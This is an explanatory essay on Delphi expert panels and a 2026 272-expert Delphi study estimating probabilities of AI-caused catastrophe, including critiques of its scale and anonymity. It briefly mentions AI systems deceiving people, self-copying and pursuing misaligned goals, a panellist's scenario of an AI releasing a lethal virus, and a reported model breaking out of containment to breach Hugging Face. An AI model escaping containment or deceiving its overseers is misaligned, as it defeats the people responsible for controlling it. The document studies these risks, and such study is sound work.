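# Delphi-style expert elicitation of machine learning researchers' views on catastrophic AI risk

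## What is a Delphi panel, and why use one to ask about AI catastrophe?

A Delphi study is a survey of a panel of experts that runs in two or more rounds. Panellists fill in a questionnaire privately. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, and the panellists answer the same questions again, revising their answers if they wish. Nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer. Technology forecasters and medical researchers have used the method for decades, and researchers have more recently used it to ask whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The largest such study had 272 experts.

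"Catastrophe" here means very large harm, but the threshold varies between studies. One questionnaire may set it at a million deaths and another at human extinction. Many readers of these studies mainly want to know what machine learning researchers think, because these researchers develop the methods by which computers learn from data. But a panel on AI risk may be small, and it often also includes specialists in safety, policy and ethics. Its results could therefore be a good guide to the danger but a poor guide to what machine learning researchers in general believe, or the reverse.

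### Where the method came from

Delphi began at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces it to a group of RAND logicians and mathematicians who ran experiments in the early 1950s on how well groups of experts could predict. Two RAND researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, first put it to well-known use on a military problem. Seven experts took the point of view of a Soviet planner, chose a set of American industrial targets, and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount. The study stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described it publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, giving the aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts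 could offer.

The panel answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and the third. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed them to between 167 and 360. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, gives a slightly wider final range, with the highest answer about three times the lowest, but the convergence is large on either account. Brown also records that although the experts' numbers converged, their lists of targets remained quite different, with only the steel industry common to all of them.

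Linstone and Turoff (1975) point out in *The Delphi Method* that the alternative to asking seven people was a long and costly data collection, followed by computer models almost too big for the machines of the day. Even then, they add, guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would have dominated the output. Delphi studies of AI rest on much the same reasoning. A 1964 RAND forecasting study, which covered automation and population growth among other topics, introduced the method to civilian readers, and its use spread quickly. By Linstone and Turoff's rough count, the number of Delphi studies was in the hundreds in 1969 and may have reached a thousand by 1974.

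### Four features, and the reason for each

Khodyakov (2023) lists the four standard features of a Delphi panel: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants, and a statistical summary of the group's response. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, counted three because he treated the rounds and the feedback as one feature. His version is useful because he tied each feature to a problem that arises when experts meet in person.

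Anonymity is meant to weaken the influence of dominant individuals. Dalkey wrote that the person who talks most has great influence on a group's opinion, but that there is very little correlation between how hard people press their views and how much they know. Controlled feedback, in which the organisers decide what panellists see between rounds, is meant to reduce what he called noise, or talk that serves the interests of the group or its members and does little for the problem. The statistical summary is intended to limit pressure to conform. Unlike a committee, which has to sign a joint text, a Delphi panel can finish with its members still disagreeing, and everybody's answer counts towards the result.

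### One statement, two rounds

Suppose a team wants to know what experts think of this statement: *Before 2050, an AI system will cause an event that kills at least one million people.* The study and numbers below are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical.

The organisers first decide whom to count as an expert. Brown called this an intricate problem even when the kind of expertise needed is clear, and listed several criteria: standing among peers, years of experience, the expert's own estimate of competence, and access to relevant information. The organisers then write to the people on their list, explain the topic and the number of rounds, and promise anonymity, and eleven people accept.

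In round one, a panellist receives a questionnaire with the statement, definitions of "cause" and "event", an agreement scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and a box for reasons. Without seeing the other panellists' answers, she enters a 2 and writes that so many deaths would require several separate safeguards to fail at once.

The organisers then put the eleven ratings in order: 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. The median is the sixth, or middle, rating, which is 5. To show the spread, they report the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the ratings and here goes from 3 to 6. They also condense the written reasons into a short list for and against, and remove anything that would identify the writer.

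In round two our panellist sees the statement again, along with her own rating of 2, the median of 5, the range of 3 to 6, and the list of reasons. Her rating is outside the range. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes the RAND procedure, in which the organisers invite people in that position to defend their answer or reconsider it. She moves to 4 after reading an argument that is new to her, that a single failure might be enough with an engineered virus. The panellist who gave a 1 moves only to 2 and explains why.

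The final ratings are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7. The median is still 5, and the middle half now runs from 4 to 6. The team reports both figures and the main arguments, including the dissenters', and describes the panel without linking anyone to an answer. If the team wants to write that the panel "agreed", it needs a rule for what counts as agreement, ideally one it set before sending out the first questionnaire.

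Five of the eleven changed their rating, and all five moved towards the median. The figures do not show whether they moved because of the arguments or simply because they saw the majority's ratings. A single Delphi study usually cannot settle that question, though studies that vary the feedback provide evidence on it.

Older studies often used more rounds. Brown's worked example, a forecast of world population in the year 2000, has four. In the first, the experts give an estimate and rate their own competence. In the second, they see the median and the middle half of the estimates, and give their reasons. In the third, they criticise one another's reasons and name the arguments they find unconvincing. In the fourth, they read the counter-arguments and give a last estimate, and the median of those estimates becomes the group's answer. A two-round study allows only one exchange, so a panellist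 may never see a reply to her own argument.

### What the median hides

Many studies of AI risk use probability elicitation, asking respondents for the chance of an event as a number rather than whether they agree with a statement. The choice between reporting the mean and the median then matters a lot, because one extreme answer can change the mean greatly but barely affects the median. If ten panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and an eleventh says 90 percent, the mean is about 9 percent and the median is 1 percent.

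A few extreme answers barely move the median, but it can hide a split in the panel. Suppose five people on a panel of ten say 1 percent and five say 51 percent. With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, so here it is 26 percent, a figure that nobody on the panel holds. The interquartile range, from 1 to 51 percent, shows the split. A median without a spread is therefore close to useless on a subject where experts fall into camps, as they do on AI risk.

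### Surveys, panels, committees and the IDEA protocol

Several other methods of surveying experts resemble a Delphi study, and reports sometimes don't distinguish between them. The methods differ mainly in how many times experts answer and what they see of one another's answers.

| Format | Who takes part | How they answer | What they see of others' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Anyone in a defined population who replies | Once, alone | Nothing |
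| Standing forecasting panel | A fixed group that stays on for months or years | Alone, to new questions as they come | Varies; revision after feedback is optional |
| Face-to-face committee | A small group | Jointly, after debate | Everything, with names attached |
| Delphi study | Chosen experts | Alone, two or more times to the same questions | An anonymous summary between rounds |
| IDEA protocol | Chosen experts, usually few | Alone, before and after a discussion | First-round answers, then the discussion itself |

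For claims about machine learning researchers, the most important difference between a survey and a Delphi study is how participants are chosen. A survey team tries to reach a whole population, or a fair sample of it, so that the share of respondents who hold a view estimates the share in the population. Delphi organisers pick people for what they know. The engineer Granger Morgan, who has run many expert studies on climate and energy, writes in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that most expert elicitation aims to capture the range of responsible judgement in a field, which does not require a statistically representative sample. That is a sensible aim, but it means that "70 percent of the panel agreed" does not estimate how much of the field agrees.

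A standing panel has a strength that a Delphi study usually lacks. Its organisers can ask about events a few months away, wait, and score the forecasts, and so learn which members deserve a hearing on longer questions. (How far skill at short-run forecasts carries over to catastrophes is another matter.)

Delphi's advantages over a committee are partly practical. Linstone and Turoff note that a committee works for small groups whose members are all free at the same time, while a Delphi panel can be large and its members can answer when it suits them. The drawbacks are delays between rounds and a good deal of work for the organisers. Because panel members communicate only in writing, they also miss one another's tone of voice, gestures and facial expressions.

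The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to restore some of that conversation. Its main manual is *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues. Each expert first investigates the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees the estimates and discusses them, with a facilitator to keep order. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these using a mathematical rule, often a simple average. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to bring out evidence and catch misreadings of the question. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested this modified Delphi approach on natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, and found that it helped to remove ambiguity in the wording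 of questions. This matters for AI risk because two experts who put different numbers on "an AI catastrophe" may have different events in mind, and a written summary of ratings will not always show it.

### Why organisers use it for AI catastrophe

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because none has happened. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes expert elicitation as a tool for situations where data are absent or uninformative but someone must still make a critical decision.

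Data is also scarce for harms well short of catastrophe. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the harm AI could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but found too little data on realised harm to check their models against. So they break a risk into parts: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Where data is missing, they use the IDEA protocol to ask experts for a best guess and a range for each part. This asks less of experts than a direct question about the chance of disaster, since a computer security specialist has at least seen attackers at work and can say something informed about one step of an attack.

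Another reason to use a panel is that experts disagree. Well-known AI scientists put the probability of an AI disaster anywhere from nearly zero to more than 50%, so the answer from a single adviser depends heavily on who is asked. Linstone and Turoff listed disagreement severe enough to need a referee among the conditions that favour Delphi. They also warned that if the organisers ignore dissent, dissenters get discouraged and drop out, leaving an artificial consensus.

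A few AI scientists and company heads are known far outside the field for their views on extinction, and some of them employ, fund or once taught other potential panelists. A young researcher might keep quiet in a room with one of them. Anonymous questionnaires hide who made each argument, though panelists may still remember what these well-known figures have said in public.

### Is pooled opinion evidence of anything?

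The best-known attack on Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and found that the method fell well short of professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman's complaints included vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues, group suggestion that passed for consensus, and panels of "experts" whose answers in many cases looked just like those of laypeople. The central charge was that Delphi produced "aggregate raw opinion presented as systematic prediction". Sackman argued that the accuracy of the answers must remain suspect unless the questions are tied to outcomes that can be checked independently, and recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. Sackman suggested that most published Delphi results were unreliable, but did not claim to have proved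 it.

Dalkey had already conceded part of this, writing that several people have at least as much relevant information as one, but also at least as much misinformation, and that a poor procedure may pool the misinformation. He sorted the material decision-makers receive into knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and opinion, which lies between. Delphi was meant for opinion, and he found it hard to say how useful refined speculation would be. Much of what experts believe about AI catastrophe could be classed as either opinion or speculation.

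Morgan's objection is more serious, because no procedure can supply knowledge that the experts lack. People can know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for predicting it. The more a question depends on individual and social behaviour rather than well-tested science, the more Morgan doubts that predictive expertise exists. An AI catastrophe would depend on what companies build, what governments permit and what attackers attempt, and an expert in training neural networks may know no more about any of these than a newspaper reader. Morgan also prefers showing the range of expert judgements to merging them, because a merged answer may represent nobody's view when the experts work from different theories.

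Defenders reply that good data are rarely available as an alternative to a panel. Morgan (2014) argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that elicitation is no low-cost substitute for research, but is legitimate where the best available research will still leave too little to go on when the decision is due. A minister or a company board must then choose whose judgement to act on, and there is a simple mathematical argument for using the group's. Suppose the true value lies above the panel's median. Everyone at or below the median, which is at least half the panel, is then at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. So the median always does at least as well as half the panel, and someone who cannot tell the good experts from the bad does no worse, on that measure, by taking the median than by picking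 one expert at random. Dalkey called this a very weak statement, and it is, but it needs no assumptions about how the answers are distributed. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues also found in their natural resource test that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones.

I think this reply is correct, but it establishes less than many readers of Delphi reports would like.

A panel is likely to be more accurate than one expert picked at random, but it may still be inaccurate. If everyone on it shares a mistaken assumption, the median will reflect that mistake, and a second round will not remove it. In the test on natural resources, the organisers could tell that the pooled judgements were better because they had the correct answers. A panel on AI catastrophe has no such answers, and when panellists rate their agreement with a statement, there is no true value for the median to be close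 to. Such a study directly records what a particular group of people thought after reading a summary of one another's reasons.

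## What did the largest Delphi study of AI risk do and find?

The study with 272 experts came out in June 2026. MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing, ran it with researchers at the University of Queensland in Australia. The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

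The questionnaire counted many things besides mass death as a catastrophe, and some of them are far more likely. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) therefore didn't quite report what the panel said when it wrote that experts see a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weaponry or of mass harm that could kill millions.

The team wanted to rank risks so that governments and companies could decide which to tackle first. Most earlier surveys had asked about the danger from AI as a whole, which is little help to a regulator deciding whether to prioritize, for example, fraud or bioweapons.

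### Who was on the panel

Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant jobs included posts at AI labs, safety organisations, government AI agencies and think tanks, and university positions focused on AI governance or risk. Of the 272 panellists, 269 met the job requirement and 228 met both requirements.

To recruit the panel, the team emailed people from a database it had compiled from conference attendance, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a public self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the emails and the nominations by colleagues, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. The response rate is unknown for those who came through the form or the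 networks. They make up about a quarter of those who finished if "completed" refers to all three rounds, or about two fifths of the whole panel if it refers to the first round.

Of the panellists, 214 (79 percent) finished all three rounds. The panel covered 37 countries, though 79 percent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Among those who named a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government, and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models.

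The panellists were specialists in AI risk with varied backgrounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions risk managers at financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and national policymakers. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, whose affiliations include MIT's computer science laboratory, an Italian law firm, a Canadian bank and a university animal welfare programme. Saeri and colleagues do not report how many panellists do machine learning research. Panellists most often claimed expertise in the lack of transparency in AI systems (163 people) and governance failure (155).

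The study is therefore not a poll of machine learning researchers, and there is some reason to expect that such a poll would give lower estimates of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a one-off survey of AI experts, found that the respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe.

### How the panel gave its probabilities

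The 24 risks are the categories used in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Some are harms that people already suffer, such as fraud, toxic content and loss of privacy. Others are conditions that could lead to harm, such as a race between developers or a failure of regulation. One concerns the welfare of AI systems. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of possible raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

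For each risk, each panellist spread 100 points over five levels of harm, once for each of two scenarios. According to MIT FutureTech, the points showed how likely the risk was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. The first scenario, "business as usual", assumes that organisations and governments carry on as they are and take no further measures aimed at AI. The second, "pragmatic mitigations", assumes that they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. It accepted that panellists might therefore have different policies in mind.

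Panellists also saw a table that defined the levels for ten areas of harm. Here are the definitions for three of them, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
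| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Suppose a hypothetical panellist assigns 5, 20, 40, 25 and 10 points to the five severity levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Her probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. Her expected severity is the average of the levels, weighted by her points: 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.15. The team averaged each figure over everyone who rated the risk.

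The 21.5 percent figure is the average number of points that panellists put on "catastrophic", not the share of panellists who expect a catastrophe. The two are easy to confuse because a chart caption in MIT's *Severity & Concern* describes the bars as the percentage who chose "Catastrophic". A minority of very high answers can also pull up the average, and Saeri and colleagues write that the panel diverged sharply on how many points to put at the top of the scale.

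### Three rounds, with the old answers filled in

The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional written reasons. In October, the panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and one another's anonymous comments, and could then revise their answers. The team repeated the process in November. A short summary written by a language model appeared above the comments.

The supplement reproduces this feedback for one risk, misalignment, in which AI systems pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. According to the summary, some panellists thought that by 2030 models could carry out engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, enough for a sustained cyberattack. Others thought that AI has no goals and that any harm comes from the human values people put into it. Panellists could also open the 12 original comments below the summary.

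When panellists returned for a new round, the form already contained their earlier answers. This was a reasonable way to save time, given how many risks, scenarios, industries and groups of people they had to rate, but it makes unchanged ratings hard to interpret. A panellist may have read the arguments and decided to keep her rating, or she may have clicked through without reconsidering it.

Neither the article nor the text of the supplement reports how far the ratings moved. The published comments show only that some panellists changed their minds. One revised several scores for competition between developers after reading the others' comments and coming to think that many severe scenarios start with cutting corners on safety. Another moved the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures among interacting AI systems. Several others wrote that they were keeping their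 scores.

Participants may also have had fewer chances to revise their catastrophe figures than "three rounds" suggests. The supplement labels its example of feedback on vulnerability as from rounds two and three, but its example of feedback on severity as from round three only. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to settle this. Until someone does, it is hard to know what the Delphi procedure added, since a single survey of the same people might have produced much the same 21.5 percent.

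### What the panel concluded

The team ranked the risks by expected severity. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for the top five and for misalignment, which ranked lower.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 | 11% |
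| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 | Between 5 and 10% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | In a chart only | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or self-copying, whether the resulting harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to carry out attacks. The 17 percent figure for misalignment is calculated from Saeri and colleagues' report that the probability fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent.

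The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many random samples from the panel's answers and records how much the mean varies. They show roughly how much a figure might change with a different panel of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed or whether they were right. The intervals are wide enough to make the order of the top risks uncertain. The expected severities are even closer together, from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-level scale, so I would not put much weight on which risk came first.

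The ranking by expected severity differs from a ranking by probability of catastrophe. The panel gave misalignment about a 17 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 12.8 percent for false information, yet false information ranks higher. This can happen because expected severity depends on all five levels, so a risk that is almost certain to do moderate damage can score above one that will probably do little but might do enormous damage. Axios wrongly presented the top five as the risks with the highest probabilities of catastrophe.

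The panellists' comments on misalignment suggest that they were not all rating the same danger. One described an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and, while trying to solve a human problem, creates a virus that escapes and kills humanity. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a target such as profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller harms, and said this was why their points were less polarised than they would have been for a single superintelligence.

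Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-level scale. With mitigation, the estimated probability of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent), and power centralisation. It was at least 5 percent for all 24 risks.

The largest falls in percentage points came among risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues warn that this may be partly because a high figure has further to fall. Most of the falls in the table are similar in proportion. The probabilities for dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment each fell by a little under half, while the probability for competitive dynamics fell by about 58 percent. One panellist thought there were easy ways to reduce this competition, such as a mutual insurance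 company through which developers would police one another.

Treating these falls as estimates of what a policy would achieve would be a mistake, because the same people answered for both scenarios and few would say that sensible precautions make things worse. One panellist later wondered how much of a drop of about 5 points came from a habit of shifting by round numbers.

Each panellist also saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 percent of panellists, followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Some of the answers did not match the severity ratings well. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity, perhaps because panellists could pick risks outside their own field when choosing concerns.

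The panel often agreed in its ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. It judged users and the general public the most exposed to AI risks, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and government bodies the most responsibility for addressing them. The team set a consensus threshold for these ratings but not for the probabilities of catastrophe, so the study does not show that the experts agreed on 21.5 percent.

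### A million deaths or $100 billion

A risk could reach the top level through any of the ten areas of harm, for example by causing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a global collapse of democracy, or a global loss of privacy. Panellists gave one set of points for all ten areas together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 21.5 percent refers to mass death and how much to financial losses.

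The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. A loss of $100 billion worldwide over five years averages $20 billion a year, and several panellists concluded on that basis that the world had already passed the threshold. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, and another made the same claim about financial scams that use AI. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if AI was making society as a whole better off.

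Other panellists may have applied a much stricter test, because the definition is inconsistent. The table describes a catastrophic financial loss as an "economic collapse" but gives a range that starts at $100 billion. That is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, far too small to count as a collapse. Panellists who relied on the description were answering a different question from those who relied on the figure.

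The team knew that the scale was a problem. It raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after six experts thought aloud while testing the survey, because some harms already exceeded $10 billion every year. But "severe" still ended at $10 billion, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between the two figures. Saeri and colleagues also concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent across areas of harm, and that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. The financial and death thresholds are not equivalent either, since $100 billion divided by a million deaths is $100,000 per death, a small fraction of the value that American safety regulators place on a life.

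Axios printed the full definition a few lines below its opening sentence, but readers will remember "could kill millions". That phrase describes only one of the ways a risk could qualify, and probably not the main one for power centralisation.

The loose definition also weakens the researchers' strongest conclusion, that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, the project's senior researcher, makes the comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). One of the two frameworks that the paper cites is a US government guideline on dam safety. A 10 percent chance that worldwide losses from AI-assisted fraud will reach $20 billion a year is unwelcome, but it isn't comparable to a 10 percent chance that a dam will burst and drown people,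 which is plainly intolerable. Some panellists thought that fraud losses had already reached that level.

### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

In the study's estimates, 18 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. These chances can't simply be added to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, so they don't show that one is almost certain. The five most severe risks add up to 89.9 percent, and including misalignment takes the total above 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

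Adding probabilities is correct only if no two of the events can happen together, but these can, and often they would be the same event. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, which could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a company had rushed to release that system to beat a rival, and regulators had failed to stop it, an attack with the bioweapon would also count under competitive dynamics and governance failure. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, a member of the research team, describing competitive dynamics as a risk that creates other risks. One panellist put 40 percent on catastrophe from governance failure because they saw it as a direct cause of the other harms.

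The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. In a simplified case, 18 risks each have a probability of exactly 10 percent. If they are independent, meaning that one catastrophe doesn't change the likelihood of the others, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If they always occur together, it is 10 percent. The panel's answers are compatible with anything from 10 to 85 percent in this case, because nobody asked the panellists how the risks were related. A different group of people rated each risk, which makes the figures even harder to combine. MIT Sloan warns in its press release against turning them into a single number.

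Anyone who wants the overall chance of an AI catastrophe will have to ask for it directly.

### Limits, and a missing comparison

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was likely biased. Its members know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research found that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than other experts. And because panellists rated only the risks they knew about, each risk was rated by people who had chosen to work on it. All three biases would probably raise the estimates.

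Environmental harm is one of only five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations, but that result comes from at most 34 people, all of whom named it as an area of their expertise. The result may be correct, but we would also expect it if people who study a danger tend to take it seriously.

The claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is also weak, because one of the 24 is the welfare of AI systems. The table of harms did not include harm to AI systems, and panellists disagreed about whether to rate harm to machines or harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and asked readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant, but they still included it in their claim about all 24.

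The answers are also a year old, since the panel finished in November 2025. When Axios covered the study in July 2026, it noted that an OpenAI model had just broken out of its containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Panellists might give different numbers now, particularly for misalignment and cyberattacks.

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the results in a forum post, and a commenter named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of each harm instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because people are building it into practically everything.

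One panellist had the same difficulty deciding whether harm meant all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The panellist's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients. These patients are therefore less likely to receive a transplant, and some die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover. Whether the formula has caused deaths depends on what would have happened without it, and the survey gave no instructions on how to account for that.

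I think Grilo's objection is good, but it applies much more to some risks than to others. Criminals were stealing large sums online long before they had language models, and one panellist called the environmental danger severe even without AI. For fraud, cyberattacks, inequality and the environment, a large part of the panel's probability could be for harm that would have happened without AI. Comparing the two scenarios doesn't show how much, because both include AI. The risk from misalignment, whatever its probability, is entirely due to AI, because it requires AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

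## Does anonymity make experts more candid?

Saeri and colleagues name most of their 272 panellists. Besides the five core researchers, the paper has 183 authors, many of whom sat on the panel, and the acknowledgements name another 54 participants. Even if all 183 were panellists, that leaves 35 unnamed. The team thanks the unnamed panellists collectively as experts who chose to remain anonymous. The paper doesn't attribute individual ratings, so readers can find out that a particular professor took part but not how many points she put on catastrophe.

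"Anonymity" can mean that organisers hide panellists' identities from one another, that the organisers themselves can't trace answers to individuals, or that the public never learns who said what. A study can offer one of these without the others. An expert who fears a famous colleague needs a different kind of anonymity than an expert who fears her employer.

### Hidden from whom?

Delphi organisers can usually see who gave which answer, because they need to send reminders and return each panellist's earlier ratings. Delphi researchers call this quasi-anonymity. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for a study of tic disorders in children, describes it unusually clearly. Panellists can't identify one another, but the steering committee sees individual answers so that it can write personal feedback and remind people who haven't replied.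 At the end, the committee will publish the list of panellists but never reveal who gave which answer.

Some organisers also hide experts' identities from the research team. In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, nobody on the team could see identifiable answers. This was easier than usual because the study needed only one round, so there was no personal feedback to send. For the three-round study *Development of A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses (AGReMA)*, the organisers planned to have an outside company run the survey and remove names before passing on the answers.

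The AI study seems closer to the usual arrangement. The survey system must have linked each person's rounds to pre-fill the forms, so someone on the team could probably have connected a rating to a person. Saeri and colleagues removed all identifiers from the comments they printed, but a comment's content can still reveal who wrote it, and one mentions the writer's own research on AI fairness and safety. The published data might also identify people if the files list employer and region beside the ratings, since only nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies and only two gave Africa as their region.

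Publishing the members' names can also weaken anonymity in a small panel. If eleven named experts all rate a statement 6 or 7, every reader knows roughly what each of them thinks.

A study report that says only "responses were anonymous" is incomplete. In *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus studies in health research, Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) recommend that authors state who was anonymous to whom, and why.

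### What it should change, and what it costs

When a panel hides its members' identities from one another, a junior researcher at an AI company can contradict the most famous person in her field without him knowing it was her, and the others will read her argument without knowing she is junior.

Anonymity also helps well-known experts. *Development of the Korean framework for senior-friendly hospitals* gives the standard reasoning, that anonymity lets people change their minds without losing respect. A researcher who has defended a risk estimate at conferences for years can double it in the second round without the other participants knowing who changed it.

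Hiding panellists' identities from each other doesn't protect a junior researcher from her employer, who isn't on the panel. For that, she needs the organisers to keep her answer from the public, and she has to believe they will. She may also want to hide it from the organisers, because AI risk is a small field and they may one day review her papers or job application.

Some panellists in the AI study criticised others bluntly. One dismissed other panellists' reasoning about biased training data as a "mere hand-waving argument". Another complained that some experts were overlooking how often users deliberately provoke toxic content. They might have been just as blunt under their own names.

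The most obvious drawback of anonymity is that experts may answer less carefully. They lose little by giving a thoughtless answer if their names will never appear beside it, and a long questionnaire gives them many opportunities to do so. Logullo and colleagues raise the related problem that nobody is accountable for an individual vote. Khodyakov writes in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (i2Insights, 2023) that panellists find anonymity frustrating because they often want to know something about the other participants to put their answers in context.

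Anonymity hides each writer's expertise, which is a serious drawback when the subject is as broad as AI catastrophe. If someone puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 30 percent, it matters whether that person is a virologist or a lawyer. Organisers can restore some of this information by printing each writer's field beside the comment, though on a small panel the field may identify the person.

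Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously and reported the ratings only in aggregate, which they also present as a safeguard against conflicts of interest. This safeguard seems to me only partial. Anonymity may free a panellist from her employer's expectations, but she still has a financial interest through her salary and perhaps her shares. Because the ratings are aggregated, readers can't check whether panellists with such interests answered differently. It would be useful to know, for example, whether the nine panellists from frontier companies agreed with the rest about how much responsibility AI developers bear.

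### What the experiments found

No trial appears to have randomly split a Delphi panel into a named half and an anonymous half. The closest substitute involved AI researchers, but it concerned the quality of papers rather than catastrophic risk.

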